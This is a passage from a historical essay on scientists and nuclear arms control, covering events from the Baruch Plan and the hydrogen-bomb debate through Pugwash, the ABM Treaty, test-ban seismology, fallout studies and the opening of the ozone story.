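| Response to violations | Other states use the warning time to act | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no state can veto | Each state punishes its own violators; the Security Council veto remains |

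Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought this was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could decide whether to go to war regardless of the voting rules. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before anyone had verified that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb, and historians doubt that Soviet leaders expected the Americans to accept it.

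In December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No agreement could work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention amounted to a refusal. Talks continued without result, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Explanations of the failure

Wallace blamed the American terms, saying that the Soviet Union had two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The criticism is fair, but much of it also applies to the plan that Oppenheimer drafted. Barnard and colleagues also wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, and they reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still have its plants and be "in a favorable position". Without Baruch's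 changes, the two governments would have had less to disagree about, but the Soviet Union would still have had to reveal its resources while the Americans kept their bombs.

Another explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have rejected any plan that denied him one. The Soviet project continued throughout the talks, but so did the American one. Zaidi and Dafoe say that both governments came to negotiate largely for propaganda, and that the Truman administration had lost hope of agreement by mid-1946. By contrast, the foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* describes the proposal as "an early, serious attempt" at control. The consultants who designed it were serious, but the officials who took it over had much less faith in it.

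Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more causes than it needed. In their view, any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a mortal threat to Moscow, because it would have opened the country to a rival that already had the bomb. Better advice and cleverer negotiators could not have removed this obstacle. They add that their account of Stalin's motives is less certain than their account of American politics, because they had much less historical work on the Soviet side to draw on. The obstacle does seem decisive for 1946, but it was partly technical, since satellites later let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory.

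### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Bush and James Conant, a chemist who helped direct wartime research, had predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to consider a much larger weapon, the "Super" or hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners wrote that the bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

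The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), about a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October and heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the commission's intelligence staff. All eight members present, including Oppenheimer, Conant, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, opposed the programme.

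Some of their reasons were practical. Nobody knew whether the design would work, although the committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* adds that the programme would have taken resources from ordinary atomic bombs, which could already deter a Soviet attack. The advisers' main objection, however, was that once designers could ignite the new weapon, they could make it as powerful as they liked, provided that it could still be delivered.

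The advisers disagreed about what the government should promise. Conant, Oppenheimer and four others wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage of the hydrogen bomb and that the United States should never produce it. They hoped to set an example of limits on war. Fermi and Rabi, in the minority, used stronger moral language, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they made restraint depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb.

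Fermi and Rabi's proposal also avoided the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan, because it would not have required inspectors to enter anyone's factories. A country could hardly perfect a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi expected other countries to detect a test from a distance, as the Americans had just done with the Soviet atomic bomb.

The commissioners were divided over the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs wanted it, as did Senator McMahon, whom the scientists had supported in 1946. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied for it, so Truman could have found eminent physicists to support either decision. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the bomb would continue. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

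Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically right. The American test of a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons in November 1952 supports his view. Such a bomb could have destroyed most of a large city, so waiting to develop the hydrogen bomb would not have left the United States defenceless. But this does not show that the Soviet Union would have held back too. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

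### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with access to secrets. In December 1953 the commission suspended his clearance. Its chairman was then Lewis Strauss, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. The charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, a false account he gave security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

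The hearing took place in April and May 1954. Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, pressed Oppenheimer on whether he had opposed the hydrogen bomb or only a crash programme to build it. Oppenheimer conceded that the statement he had signed "opposed the program" (reprinted in Time, *The Oppenheimer Case*). Rabi objected that the government could ignore Oppenheimer without putting him on trial: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (quoted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

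The hearing board found J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed, four to one, on 29 June 1954, the day before his contract expired. Its majority cited his character and associations and said his advice on the hydrogen bomb was not a ground for the decision. That claim is hard to accept entirely, because the commission had known about most of the other charges when it cleared him in 1947. In 2022 the energy secretary voided the decision, citing a flawed process.

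The hearing ended Oppenheimer's influence, but it may not have deterred other scientists. Rabi had defended him and still chaired the advisory committee until 1956. Hans Bethe, who also defended him, later advised President Eisenhower. Helping the prosecution could also harm a scientist's standing. Many scientists blamed Teller for testifying against Oppenheimer, and some refused to shake his hand.

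Fear had also begun to affect scientists well before 1954. In 1946, rumours that a congressional committee would investigate scientists at Oak Ridge weakened their support for international control, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. In 1948, the same committee publicly called the physicist Edward Condon a weak link in atomic security. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviets, and the FBI then watched advocates of arms control closely. Von Hippel dates the decline of the Federation of American Scientists to this period, and the federation did not recover until 1970.

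Advisers may have kept moral objections to themselves because of what happened to Oppenheimer at his 1954 hearing, but this is hard to confirm because people rarely record the advice they decide not to give. Advisers also had an earlier reason for caution, since Truman had overruled the moral argument against the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

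## How scientists on both sides of the Cold War came to share ideas on arms control

In the mid-1950s, some scientists stopped relying on their own governments to listen. They tried to talk to scientists in the rival bloc, who might be able to influence the governments there.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

The effort began on 23 December 1954, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC talk called "Man's Peril". Nine months earlier, fallout from the American "Bravo" test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, Russell thought the next step should be an authoritative scientific statement about what a nuclear war would do. He turned the talk into a draft statement and sent it to eminent scientists. Albert Einstein signed it a week before he died in April 1955, and Russell read it to the press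 in London on 9 July.

Nine of the eleven signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto had Nobel Prizes. Only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc (Kraft and Sachse, 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*). But Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep his fission results secret in 1939, was a communist, and he worked on the text with Russell, a firm anti-communist. Percy Bridgman also signed, although he had spent years arguing that scientists should not have to answer for the uses of their work.

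*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), reproduced in full by Pugwash, argued that humanity had to give up war itself, because both sides would start making hydrogen bombs again as soon as war broke out, even if the bombs had been banned. Its signatories would still welcome, though "only as a first step", an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons as part of a general reduction of armaments, since it would ease tension and reduce the fear of surprise attack.

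Two signatories attached reservations on points that diplomats were also disputing. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, wanted the reduction to be balanced across all armaments, presumably because the West relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. Joliot-Curie wanted to renounce war only "as a means of settling differences between States", which did not rule out revolutions.

The signatories also claimed that experts' views of the danger depended on how much they knew, not on their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". This was an exaggeration, since Edward Teller knew as much about hydrogen bombs as anyone and was far less gloomy about them.

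### The first Pugwash conference

The manifesto called on scientists to meet. Russell and his colleagues planned a conference in New Delhi for December 1956, but the Suez crisis forced them to cancel it. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, had offered in 1955 to pay for a meeting at his house in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, and they then accepted. The conference took place from 7 to 10 July 1957. Russell did not attend but sent a recorded message, according to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*.

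The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* counts 22 participants from ten countries at the first Pugwash conference. Seven were American, three Soviet, three Japanese, two British and two Canadian, and one each came from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Kraft and Sachse count four Soviet participants, probably because they include Vladimir Pavlichenko, an official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences whom Scientific Russia lists beside the three scientists. Several participants, including Leo Szilard, Mark Oliphant and Victor Weisskopf, had tried to influence nuclear policy before.

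The participants formed committees on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists. In their closing statement, Pugwash (1957), they repeated that regulating war was not enough and that it had to end. But they thought it unrealistic to expect trust between the blocs to increase suddenly, and added that "even small agreements covering limited fields could be of great importance". This position was closer to arms control than the manifesto's. They also thought the greatest danger was a local war in which America and Russia intervened on opposite sides.

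Later conferences followed similar rules. A small Continuing Committee decided whom to invite, the discussions were private, and participants spoke as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Joseph Rotblat put it. These rules let a physicist try out a proposal without committing his government, which could disown the proposal if it proved embarrassing.

In practice, as Kraft and Sachse describe, participants often took positions along national and bloc lines, and the organisers knew that their ideal of scientists without allegiances was partly a myth. The myth was useful because it gave people from hostile countries a respectable reason to meet.

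The organisers also wanted the discussions to reach governments, so they invited Western scientists with official connections. Participants were supposed to pass on ideas discreetly when they got home. Some Americans stayed in close contact with the White House, partly to show foreign colleagues that they were worth talking to. Soviet participants answered to the leaders of the Academy of Sciences and to the Communist Party, which told them what positions to defend. By 1962 scientists from 25 countries had attended.

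### Adler's account of an American idea

Emanuel Adler argues that the most important idea about nuclear arms control came from an epistemic community within the United States, and that Pugwash was a "switchboard" connecting the community's members with foreigners. He describes a kind of evolution in which experts invent several ideas, a government selects one, the idea spreads to another country, and both governments eventually act on it.

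The idea was stable deterrence, in which neither side can gain by striking first, even in a crisis. At RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, Albert Wohlstetter showed in the 1950s how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. Vulnerable forces can make war more likely, because each side may think it must use them before it loses them. Thomas Schelling drew the broader conclusion that two enemies can share an interest in making their retaliatory forces hard to destroy.

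Physicists reached similar conclusions in a different way. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer who worked closely with them, directed the staff of a 1957 government study on protecting the population from nuclear attack. The study convinced him that such protection was not really feasible, however much the government spent. He then joined President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, whose members also included Hans Bethe, Isidor Rabi and Herbert York.

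The strategists and the physicists disagreed about whether weapons caused international hostility or merely resulted from it. They could still recommend the same measures for the time being, and many scientists who favoured disarmament accepted arms control as a temporary substitute. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control. An enlarged edition sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, an extraordinary number for a specialised work.

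In 1961 President Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser and created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recruited analysts from RAND. But a historian whom Adler quotes reports that most senior officers found the new theories odd, because they seemed to imply that America should neither aim at Soviet missiles nor defend its own cities.

### Why a defence can feed an arms race

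The officers had understood the theory correctly. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which shoots down incoming missiles, might make both sides less safe, even though it looks like the least threatening weapon a country could build. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Country A has 200 missiles, each with one warhead. If country B struck first, it could destroy 150 of them. A's government believes it can deter B as long as 50 missiles would reach B in retaliation.

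| Situation | A's missiles | Left after B strikes first | Reach B in retaliation | Reach B if A strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 200 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| B builds interceptors that can stop 40 missiles | 200 | 50 | 10 | 160 |
| A adds 40 missiles in reply | 240 | 90 | 50 | 200 |
| A wrongly fears the interceptors can stop 80, and adds 80 missiles | 280 | 130 | 90 | 240 |

If A replies by adding 40 missiles, B has paid for a defence but is as exposed as before. But A cannot test B's interceptors, so it may overestimate them and add 80 missiles, leaving B worse off than if it had built nothing. B may then add missiles of its own to destroy more of A's, continuing the arms race.

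Before A has had time to reply, B might also be tempted to strike first in a crisis, because it could then limit A's retaliation to 10 missiles. A knows this, so it has more reason to fire early.

The argument depends on costs. Most American physicists who worked on the problem thought extra warheads and decoys would be cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. If interceptors became cheap and reliable enough, the side adding warheads could not keep up. *The Purposes of Arms Control* also cites scholars who doubt that weapons can be sorted into stabilising and destabilising kinds. A leader might also reasonably prefer 160 incoming missiles to 200 if the defence saved millions of lives.

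### From Udaipur to Glassboro

Soviet officials initially had little interest in this reasoning. Western experts went to official talks in Geneva in 1958 on preventing surprise attack expecting to convince the Soviet side by logical argument, but the talks ended without agreement.

In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Ruina had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In talks that year, American scientists argued that a determined opponent could overcome any missile defence, that building one would lead the other side to build more offensive missiles, and that the American and Soviet governments should limit such defences by treaty.

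Matthew Evangelista explains in his introduction to the forum he wrote with colleagues that Soviet scientists did not at first accept a form of deterrence that required both sides to keep nuclear weapons, and that their American colleagues worked hard to persuade them. The official Soviet position was general and complete disarmament. In November 1964 the Soviet army paraded what appeared to be an ABM interceptor through Moscow.

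The Americans kept trying, and in 1965 Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had been at Pugwash in 1957, began bringing together a smaller group of American and Soviet specialists. The group met for ten years, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, attended some of its meetings. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996) examines this group together with the Pugwash Conferences. Kubbig elsewhere calls the scientists "icebreakers".

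But Soviet leaders had still not accepted the idea in June 1967, three and a half years after Udaipur, when President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara told Kosygin that a Soviet missile defence would force the United States to build more offensive missiles. According to American accounts, Kosygin was indignant and replied that defence was moral and offence immoral.

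The American government had not fully accepted the idea either. In September 1967 McNamara gave a speech about what he called the "action-reaction phenomenon" in the arms race, and ended it by announcing an American ABM system. The system, Sentinel, was officially meant to stop a small Chinese attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and many members of Congress wanted a missile defence, and Johnson did not want Republicans to accuse him before the 1968 election of neglecting one.

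### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Soviet government agreed in the summer of 1968 to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. Soviet negotiators then pressed for limits on defences, which Kosygin had opposed at Glassboro.

Meanwhile, scientists had taken the argument to the American public. Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, explained in *Scientific American* in March 1968 how an attacker could defeat an ABM system. Several former presidential advisers testified against it in Congress. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported missile defence, complained that about 90% of the scientists who normally spoke publicly on defence were against it. People living near the planned sites also objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. Richard Nixon, who became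 president in 1969, moved most of the planned defences from cities to missile silos. That August, funding for the revised system survived in the Senate by one vote.

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences but allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Each side would verify compliance with its own satellites and other instruments, and promised not to interfere with the other's. This avoided the need for inspections, which the two governments had disagreed about in 1946. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers, leaving the Soviet Union with more than the United States.

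Adler sees the treaty as the point when the American experts' idea became shared practice. His best evidence is the Soviet reversal after Glassboro. American participants credit two senior Soviet scientists with helping to bring about that reversal. Lev Artsimovich directed Soviet research on nuclear fusion, and Mikhail Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences and headed its Pugwash group. Both had taken part in the unofficial talks.

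Evangelista looked for confirmation in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and the Party's Central Committee. He particularly valued a September 1972 report by Millionshchikov on fifteen years of Soviet participation in Pugwash. Millionshchikov was asking the government to keep supporting the group, so he had reason to exaggerate its achievements. But his readers had access to the same officials and could check some of his claims, which makes the report better evidence than a memoir written for the public.

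In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista also explained why a few scientists might matter more in Moscow than in Washington. Very few people made Soviet security policy, and outsiders seldom reached them. An adviser who reached them could change the policy without winning over a legislature or the press.

### Other explanations for the treaty

In *What History Can Teach*, the historian James Cameron (2020) gives scientists' ideas a much smaller role in the treaty. He argues that the search for stable deterrence cannot explain why the talks began or how they developed. Nixon wanted an ABM system mainly as a bargaining chip to halt the growth of Soviet offensive forces. The public reaction against the Vietnam War was turning into a wider revolt against military spending, and the Senate vote showed him that Congress might refuse to pay for new weapons. By late 1970 he had made little progress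 on Vietnam or China and needed a diplomatic success before the 1972 election, so the White House sped up the arms talks.

The Soviet Union had its own reasons for arms control. It was approaching parity with the United States in missile launchers and wanted the Americans to recognise this. Adler himself adds that Soviet leaders feared American technology and hoped to spend less on weapons. Missile defences were also extremely expensive, and many people in both countries doubted they would work.

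Cost alone does not explain the treaty, since a government that finds a weapon too expensive can decide not to build it. It needs a treaty if it also fears that its rival will go ahead. Soviet leaders had good reason to fear this after September 1967, when the United States announced a system likely to be better than theirs. They could have wanted to stop it without having read Schelling's work. The announcement came in the same period as the Doty group's discussions, so the timing of the Soviet reversal is consistent with both explanations. Only records of Soviet leaders' internal debates could distinguish between them.

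Events after 1972 also support Cameron. If the two governments had accepted the whole theory of stable deterrence, they would have restricted missiles with several warheads aimed at different targets. One such missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gives an advantage to whichever side fires first. The Pentagon had defended these missiles partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, and it kept deploying them after the treaty had removed that reason. Nixon's administration expected to have about 3,200 such warheads by 1977. In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks".

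Cameron thinks American leaders wanted a technological lead partly to reassure their allies. West Germany might build its own bomb if it stopped trusting the American promise to defend it. A strict policy of stable deterrence could therefore have undermined non-proliferation.

Still, Nixon used the arms controllers' reasoning when he told Congress that the agreements made both countries more secure by reducing fear. He doubted this in private, but experts had spent more than a decade making the argument respectable. They had also given the negotiators a coherent proposal for both sides to limit their defences, which had seemed perverse to Kosygin in 1967. Politicians looking only for savings and a successful summit seem unlikely to have thought of it so quickly. *The Purposes of Arms Control* supports a mixed explanation, because it describes how the treaty served people who wanted disarmament,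 stability or an advantage over the other side.

Another objection is that the Soviet participants may not have been persuaded of anything. In a 1982 letter to Pugwash from internal exile, Andrei Sakharov called the Soviet delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". *Two Letters to the Pugwash* describes how the letter did not reach the meeting he wrote it for. Sakharov knew the Soviet scientific establishment intimately, and his criticism makes it risky to assume that the delegates were stating their own opinions.

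However, official control also made the delegates useful. A Soviet physicist without official ties could have spoken freely, but no official would have asked him afterwards what the Americans had said. Artsimovich and Millionshchikov could raise the American proposal with officials because they were trusted insiders. Their obedience is a reason to doubt what they said at the conferences, but it has less bearing on what they may have argued in Moscow.

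### The seismic experiment of 1986

By the 1980s the two governments had a new disagreement about testing. President Reagan's administration said it could not verify a ban on all nuclear tests, partly because distant instruments might miss small underground explosions. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, arranged it on the Soviet side. That July American seismologists installed instruments at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site, and later set up two more stations in the region.

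The experiment was seriously limited because the seismologists could not record Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union was not testing in 1986, and after it resumed in February 1987 it made the Americans switch off their instruments during tests. The seismologists could still measure how quiet the ground was and how well the rock carried vibrations from earthquakes and chemical explosions. The results suggested that stations inside the country could detect much smaller explosions than distant ones could.

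The political result was more important. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors since the Baruch Plan, and American opponents of a test ban assumed they always would. Now a private American group was operating equipment near one of the most secret places in the Soviet Union, which made it much harder to argue that Moscow would never allow verification.

Scientists clearly made a difference, since they proposed the stations, negotiated the agreement and ran the equipment while the American government stood aside. It is less certain that they changed Soviet policy on inspection. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union also accepted inspections of military exercises, after diplomats had negotiated for more than two years. Gorbachev had his own reasons to open the country to inspectors, and may have let the seismologists in because they helped him show that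 he was serious.

### The end of the treaty and of the limits

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. Bush said the treaty prevented his country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states armed with a few missiles. Retaliation might not deter such an opponent, and a modest defence could stop so small an arsenal.

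Russia called the decision a mistake. The day after the withdrawal took effect, it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Both countries nevertheless continued to reduce their deployed strategic warheads, and the United States built only 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California, to protect its territory. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and said they were a response to the American withdrawal. The physicists had predicted this kind of reaction in 1964, although Putin may have had other reasons to want the weapons.

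New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two governments did not reach an agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits how many strategic weapons either country can deploy. The United States is also planning a nationwide missile defence called Golden Dome, which the ABM Treaty would have prohibited.

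## How scientific evidence of harm led to treaties, and where it did not

Open-air nuclear tests left radioactive material in food, where scientists could measure it. This made the case against testing easier to grasp than the case for limiting missile defences, which rested on abstract reasoning about how a rival would respond. Scientists later warned of two other dangers to the atmosphere, ozone loss and "nuclear winter", but only the ozone findings led to a treaty.

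### The Bravo test and Pauling's petition

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The wind blew the fallout in an unexpected direction, over the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*. According to von Hippel, the American government covered up the harm to the islanders, many of whose children developed thyroid tumours. But the boat sailed home with a sick crew, one of whom died, and a hold full of radioactive fish.

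The fishermen had been close to the explosion, but roughly half the radioactivity from the largest tests rose into the stratosphere and came down slowly over the whole world, giving everyone a very small dose. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if such tests continued, and Edward Teller answered that smoking shortened lives far more (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

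Both could be right. Suppose fallout gave each person a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Cigarettes would be far more dangerous to a smoker, but fallout would still kill 30,000 of the three billion people then alive. The real disagreement was about whether such small doses did any harm, and how to weigh deaths that nobody could identify against the military value of testing.

In 1957 Pauling and others circulated a petition against atmospheric nuclear tests, and 11,000 scientists signed it, according to von Hippel. The petition showed that many scientists were worried, but it added no evidence about small doses of radiation, and most signatories were probably not radiation experts. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and asked him whether Communists had helped with the petition.

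### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

Strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium in the body and collects in bone. The Atomic Energy Commission secretly studied it in the early 1950s. Alvarez and Mangano (2021), in *I gave my baby tooth to science*, report that this work used more than 1,500 human samples, many from dead children whose parents had not consented.

In August 1958 the biologist Herman Kalckar proposed collecting baby teeth. The crown of a baby tooth forms before and soon after birth and then keeps its strontium, so the strontium in a tooth that falls out at six reflects what the mother and infant ate about six years earlier.

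That December, the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other residents of St. Louis, began a survey of children's teeth. The physician Louise Reiss directed it, and volunteers collected teeth through schools, churches and dentists. Each child received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Parents supplied the date and place of birth and said whether the child had been bottle-fed. Because single teeth were hard to test accurately, the chemist Harold Rosenthal and his colleagues at Washington University grouped similar teeth, crushed them and measured the strontium-90 per gram of calcium. Parents had donated about 320,000 teeth by 1970.

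Reiss published the first results in 1961 as *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, based on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. The table combines figures from her article, as cited by Alvarez and Mangano, with later figures from Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*. The samples are not strictly comparable, but the rise is far too large to be explained by differences between them.

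| Birth date of St. Louis children | Strontium-90 in incisors (picocuries per gram of calcium) | Year the children turned six |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1951 | 0.19 | 1957 |
| Late 1954 | 0.59 | 1960 |
| 1956 | 2.19 | 1962 |
| 1957 | 2.79 | 1963 |
| 1958 | 3.46 | 1964 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 | 1969–1970 |

The highest values became known only years after the test ban. The survey measured exposure, and nobody at the time followed the children to see who became ill. Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects of such levels were unknown. In 2011 Mangano and a colleague reported more than twice as much strontium-90 in the teeth of 20 men who had died of cancer as in those of 40 healthy men. That sample is too small to settle whether the exposure caused cancer, and Mangano directs the group that now owns the teeth.

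President Eisenhower offered a temporary halt to testing in August 1958, before the survey began, so the survey cannot have contributed to his decision, although Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that it probably did. The survey more plausibly influenced the Senate in 1963. Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, testified for the treaty, and parents wrote to senators. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped organise the campaign, recalled that the letters persuaded senators because the writers could explain exactly why strontium-90 was dangerous. He had an interest in believing this, but the letters at least made it safer for senators to vote for a treaty with the Soviet Union.

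Government scientists had already found strontium-90 in milk. The findings in teeth probably had more effect because the teeth came from the families' own children, and because the volunteers had told thousands of parents what to look for before the results arrived.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

A treaty also required a way to detect secret tests. In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva to work one out. They soon agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and under water. Underground explosions were harder because their vibrations resemble those of earthquakes, and the experts had data from only one, the American Rainier test of 1.7 kilotons.

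The experts accepted only one method for telling explosions from earthquakes, based on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every distant instrument should first record an upward movement. An earthquake should produce a downward first movement at some of them. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would require about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The experts settled on a British compromise of about 170 posts on land and ten ships, which they expected to identify 90% of events above five kilotons. They called such a system "workable and effective".

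The agreement did not last long. American tests that October suggested that the same system would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. Physicists at RAND then calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its signal by up to 300 times. When the experts met again in late 1959, they could not agree even on how strong the October explosions had been. As Physics Today describes, each side drew a different line through the data, where *M* is seismic magnitude and *Y* is the explosive yield in kilotons:

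- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton bomb, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. This difference matters because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as such a bomb, whereas the final Soviet figure was 3,000.

Every scientist's position matched his nationality, but this does not prove that they were dishonest. Hans Bethe wanted a test ban, yet he defended the cavity theory, which made a ban harder to get. The American estimates turned out to be much too pessimistic. In 1959 the seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales say that by the early 1970s the number was clearly about zero.

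### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

By early 1963 the dispute had narrowed to how many suspicious events on Soviet territory inspectors could visit each year. President Kennedy wanted eight to ten visits and Khrushchev offered two or three. Seismologists could not determine the right number, because it depended on how much risk of cheating the Americans would accept and how much the Soviets feared espionage. Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban.

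A ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space needed no inspectors, since each side could detect most of these tests from outside the other's territory. The United States and Britain offered such a treaty in August 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it because it allowed underground tests. He accepted nearly the same text in July 1963. The evidence about fallout had changed little in those eleven months, but the Cuban Missile Crisis had made both Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to reach an agreement.

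The armed forces also gave up little under the partial ban. The United States had shown in 1957 that it could contain a test underground. Very large warheads were the hardest to test that way, but the country's new strategy of aiming at Soviet weapons made them less useful. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive programme of underground tests a condition of supporting the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, according to Physics Today's *Limited Test Ban Treaty signed* (2015).

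Scientific doubt was only part of the reason the treaty left out underground tests. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor them as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, yet the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing for more than twenty years. Several countries carried out a total of over 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty, about one a week.

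The treaty reduced fallout. In St. Louis, strontium-90 in milk fell from an average of 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 in 1967. Radioactive decay alone would have removed about 7% in that time. The level then stopped falling, probably in part because France and China, which had not signed, were still testing in the atmosphere. Underground tests also sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders (National Security Archive, 2013). The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

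### The ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. These gases are so unreactive that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Molina and Rowland reasoned that they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

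- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can react with more ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. But in 1974 nobody had observed any ozone loss.

Manufacturers argued that governments should wait for proof. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Changing forecasts gave the industry some support. The US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of 16.5% in its 1979 report, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The United States had nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Other propellants and simple pumps were already available for spray cans, but refrigerators had no equally convenient substitute for CFCs and were not covered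 by the ban.

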